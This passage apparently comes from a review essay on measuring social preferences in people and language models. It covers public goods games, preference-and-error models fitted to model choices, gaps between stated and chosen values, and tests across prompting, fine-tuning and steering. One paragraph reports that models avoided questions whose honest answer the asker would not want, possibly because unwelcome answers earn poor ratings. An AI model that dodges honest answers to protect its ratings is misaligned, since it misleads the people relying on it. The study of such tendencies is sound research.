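Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated this experiment with changes, including a quiz that participants had to answer correctly before playing. By their measure, only 2.5% to 4% of participants then misunderstood the game. Participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of types differed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of participants in the second of Wang, Li and colleagues' two studies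 still gave the wrong answer to a question from the 2016 experiment. The question asks whether the contribution that earns a player most in a single round depends on what the others give, and the correct answer is no. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that without a comparison group given fewer quiz questions, the studies can't show that the quiz reduced confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues reply, in the title of their answer to Strømland and colleagues, that confusion "should be minimized rather than used to explain cooperation".

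Other experiments have also given mixed results. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling people which strategies maximise their own income and the group's had no significant effect on how much they gave. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what others gave. Over half the players said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

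The extra money that people give to other people is the best evidence that some of the giving is social. But a researcher who treated all of the giving as concern for others would overestimate that concern, perhaps by a lot.

Experiments with AI need the same kind of control. Mohamed and colleagues used one by giving agents in Harvest a social term that put no weight on anyone else, and the group's total still rose. A researcher could test a language model by assigning it an altruistic character and describing a black box that returns tokens. If the model put in more tokens than it did with a selfish character, the prompt would have made it hand over tokens whether or not a person received them.

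### Reading a weight off behaviour

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) had a self-driving car estimate the social value orientation of the drivers around it. They modelled each driver's utility as a mix of the driver's own reward and the other driver's, with an angle setting the weights. They then calculated how drivers with different angles would move and picked the angle that best matched the observed driving. On recordings of highway traffic, this reduced the error in predicting vehicles' paths by 25%. The angle can help a car decide whether to merge, but it covers only a few seconds of driving and does not establish motive, since a driver may yield out of timidity or distraction rather than kindness.

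Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take on the problem of mistakes directly. Their model has two parts. The first describes what a language model values:

utility = { θₘ × [(1 − θₐ) × own payoff + θₐ × partner's payoff] − θₑ × payoff gap + θᵥ × environmental outcome } / 10

Here θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the partner's share of the weight on money. A θₐ of 0.5 corresponds to a weight on others of 1. A negative θₑ means the agent prefers inequality.

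The second part describes how the language model departs from the best choice. A precision parameter β sets how reliably it picks options with higher utility, from chance at β = 0 to near certainty when β is large. Four more parameters allow for discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move, and choosing at random. The researchers estimate both parts together from the language model's choices.

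An example shows why the second part matters. In the last round of a public goods game, a player can give up to ten tokens. Each token given returns 0.4 to the giver and pays the partner 0.8. Compare a purely selfish but imprecise player with a precise one that puts 30% of its weight on the partner. (Both care only about money and make no other kinds of error.)

| | β | Average given when the partner gets 0.8 per token | Average given when the partner gets 2 per token |
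|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, θₐ = 0 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Partly altruistic, θₐ = 0.3 | 20 | 2.1 | 7.9 |

At the first set of payoffs, the selfish player looks slightly more generous. Raising the partner's return shows which player takes the partner into account. Abels and colleagues vary the payoffs for this reason, using 500 scenarios in each of three games. The games are the public goods game, a collective-risk game, in which both players may lose money if they contribute too little together, and a common-pool game, in which they draw on a shared stock. The language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knows, so it doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. Such guesses are a rival explanation for much human cooperation.

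Researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, first without assigning a character. They also gave each model 15 tests like those used with people, including allocations similar to the Slider Measure's. In these tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other player's. But in all three games, their estimated altruism was close to zero. Even in final rounds, where poor planning can't explain the result, the models earned more for themselves than the tests had predicted.

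If a motive is just a stable weight, we have to decide which of these is the motive. The games agree with one another, which supports near-zero altruism. But these models may reliably share equally when the task is a simple division of points, and a person who asked one to divide something fairly would want to know that.

Abels and colleagues then assigned 24 characters, each with a different mix of priorities described in words. The extremes were clearly distinct, with altruism in the games averaging 0.05 for characters meant to have none and 0.93 for those meant to care only about the partner's payoff. Intermediate settings were hard to tell apart. Characters meant to put a third of their weight on money put an average of 0.47 on it, and those meant to put half on it averaged 0.48. A model that acts out character types would produce this pattern, though the verbal descriptions may also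 have failed to convey the difference between a third and a half. Characters meant to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

To test stability, the researchers fitted their model to a character's choices in one game and used it to predict the character's choices in another. These predictions were generally as accurate as predictions based on a player that pursued the character's intended priorities perfectly, and often more accurate. Estimates from different games also correlated closely, often more closely with each other than with the 15 tests.

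This is the best evidence so far that a prompted preference carries over between games, but it is weaker than it first appears. The prompt contained the same instructions in every game, so the estimates were bound to agree to some extent. The perfect player is also a weak baseline because it allows for almost no mistakes, while the fitted model carries its estimate of the character's mistakes into the new game. Comparing the fitted model with one that kept the error parameters but used another character's preferences would show how much the preferences contribute. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each character and each game, and they acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from errors.

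### What models endorse and what they choose

The gap between the tests and the games resembles the one economists find between what people say they prefer and what they choose. Three studies test language models for the same mismatch between statements and choices, though not mainly with social preferences.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models for a general principle and then put them in specific scenarios. They measured how much the share of answers that followed a principle changed between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was 0.20 and 0.25 respectively for questions about equality and fairness, and 0.62 and 0.29 for reciprocity.

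These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. Some scenarios changed the stakes, and a model can change its answer in response without changing its preference, just as Ann does when the reward for mutual cooperation rises. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and someone who believes they do may still choose differently. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues add that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of stated preference.

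Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the gap between the values models state and the values their choices reflect depends on which answers are permitted. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. When the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer views counted. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and the correlations dropped to around zero or below.

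A slider item forces a choice in the same way. A model that would otherwise answer "depends" still gets an angle, and the angle doesn't show how weak the preference behind it is. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its prompt and asked it to follow the ranking in the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring choices closer to the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

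Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the task they chose. More capable models chose more coherently, with fewer cycles in which they preferred one task to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed, a bias the researchers estimated and removed. This is reasonable evidence that stable dispositions exist and grow with capability, but the study measured which tasks models take on, not what they give up for others.

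One finding that bears on motives is that the models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. On the paper's scale, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. The model might be sparing the asker's feelings, or it might have learned that unwelcome answers earn poor ratings. An experiment like Batson's could distinguish these explanations, for example by letting the model leave the unwelcome answer to someone else, which would protect its rating but not the asker's feelings.

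### Four tests of a preference

The human and AI experiments suggest four ways to find out how far a preference extends. Testing the agent in a new game can distinguish a goal from a habit that served it in the old game. Changing the stakes shows whether the agent gives weight to others' payoffs or follows a rule such as "give half". Rewording or reordering the options shows whether it responds to outcomes or to words and positions. Removing or contradicting the orientation shows how much of it comes from the agent and how much from the instruction. The table lists what each method has shown so far.

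| Test | Reward term in a learning agent | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New game** | Untested, because researchers trained agents afresh for each game | Broad priorities carry over between three games (Abels and colleagues), but exact weights don't | A norm against betraying cooperators held in four new games, while a utilitarian model cooperated even where it lowered the total (Tennant and colleagues) | A vector from the dictator game raised giving in the trust game (Zhang and colleagues) |
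| **Changed stakes** | Untested after training | Models respond in roughly the right direction, but less sharply than a fixed weight implies (Saponara and colleagues) | Returning cooperation matched the target formula across new payoffs, but moving first did not (Lu and colleagues) | Giving rose even when only a tenth of the money arrived (Zhang and colleagues) |
| **Reworded or reordered options** | No wording to change, though researchers could change how the game looks | Reversing the slider's options shifted scores when models had no assigned orientation (Saponara and colleagues); little evidence with one | The norm survived new names for the moves, but play changed when two familiar labels swapped meanings (Tennant and colleagues) | Researchers used rewordings to find the vector, not to test it |
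| **Orientation removed or contradicted** | The trained behaviour continues without the reward, whether or not a goal lies behind it | Removing the prompt restores the default, and a prompt to be selfish barely moved GPT-4o (Lu and colleagues) | The effect lasts without a prompt, and moral training gave the largest model partial resistance to immoral characters (Singh) | The effect ends with the steering; putting "selfish" feature values into a generous prompt cut giving by 10 points (Zhang and colleagues) |
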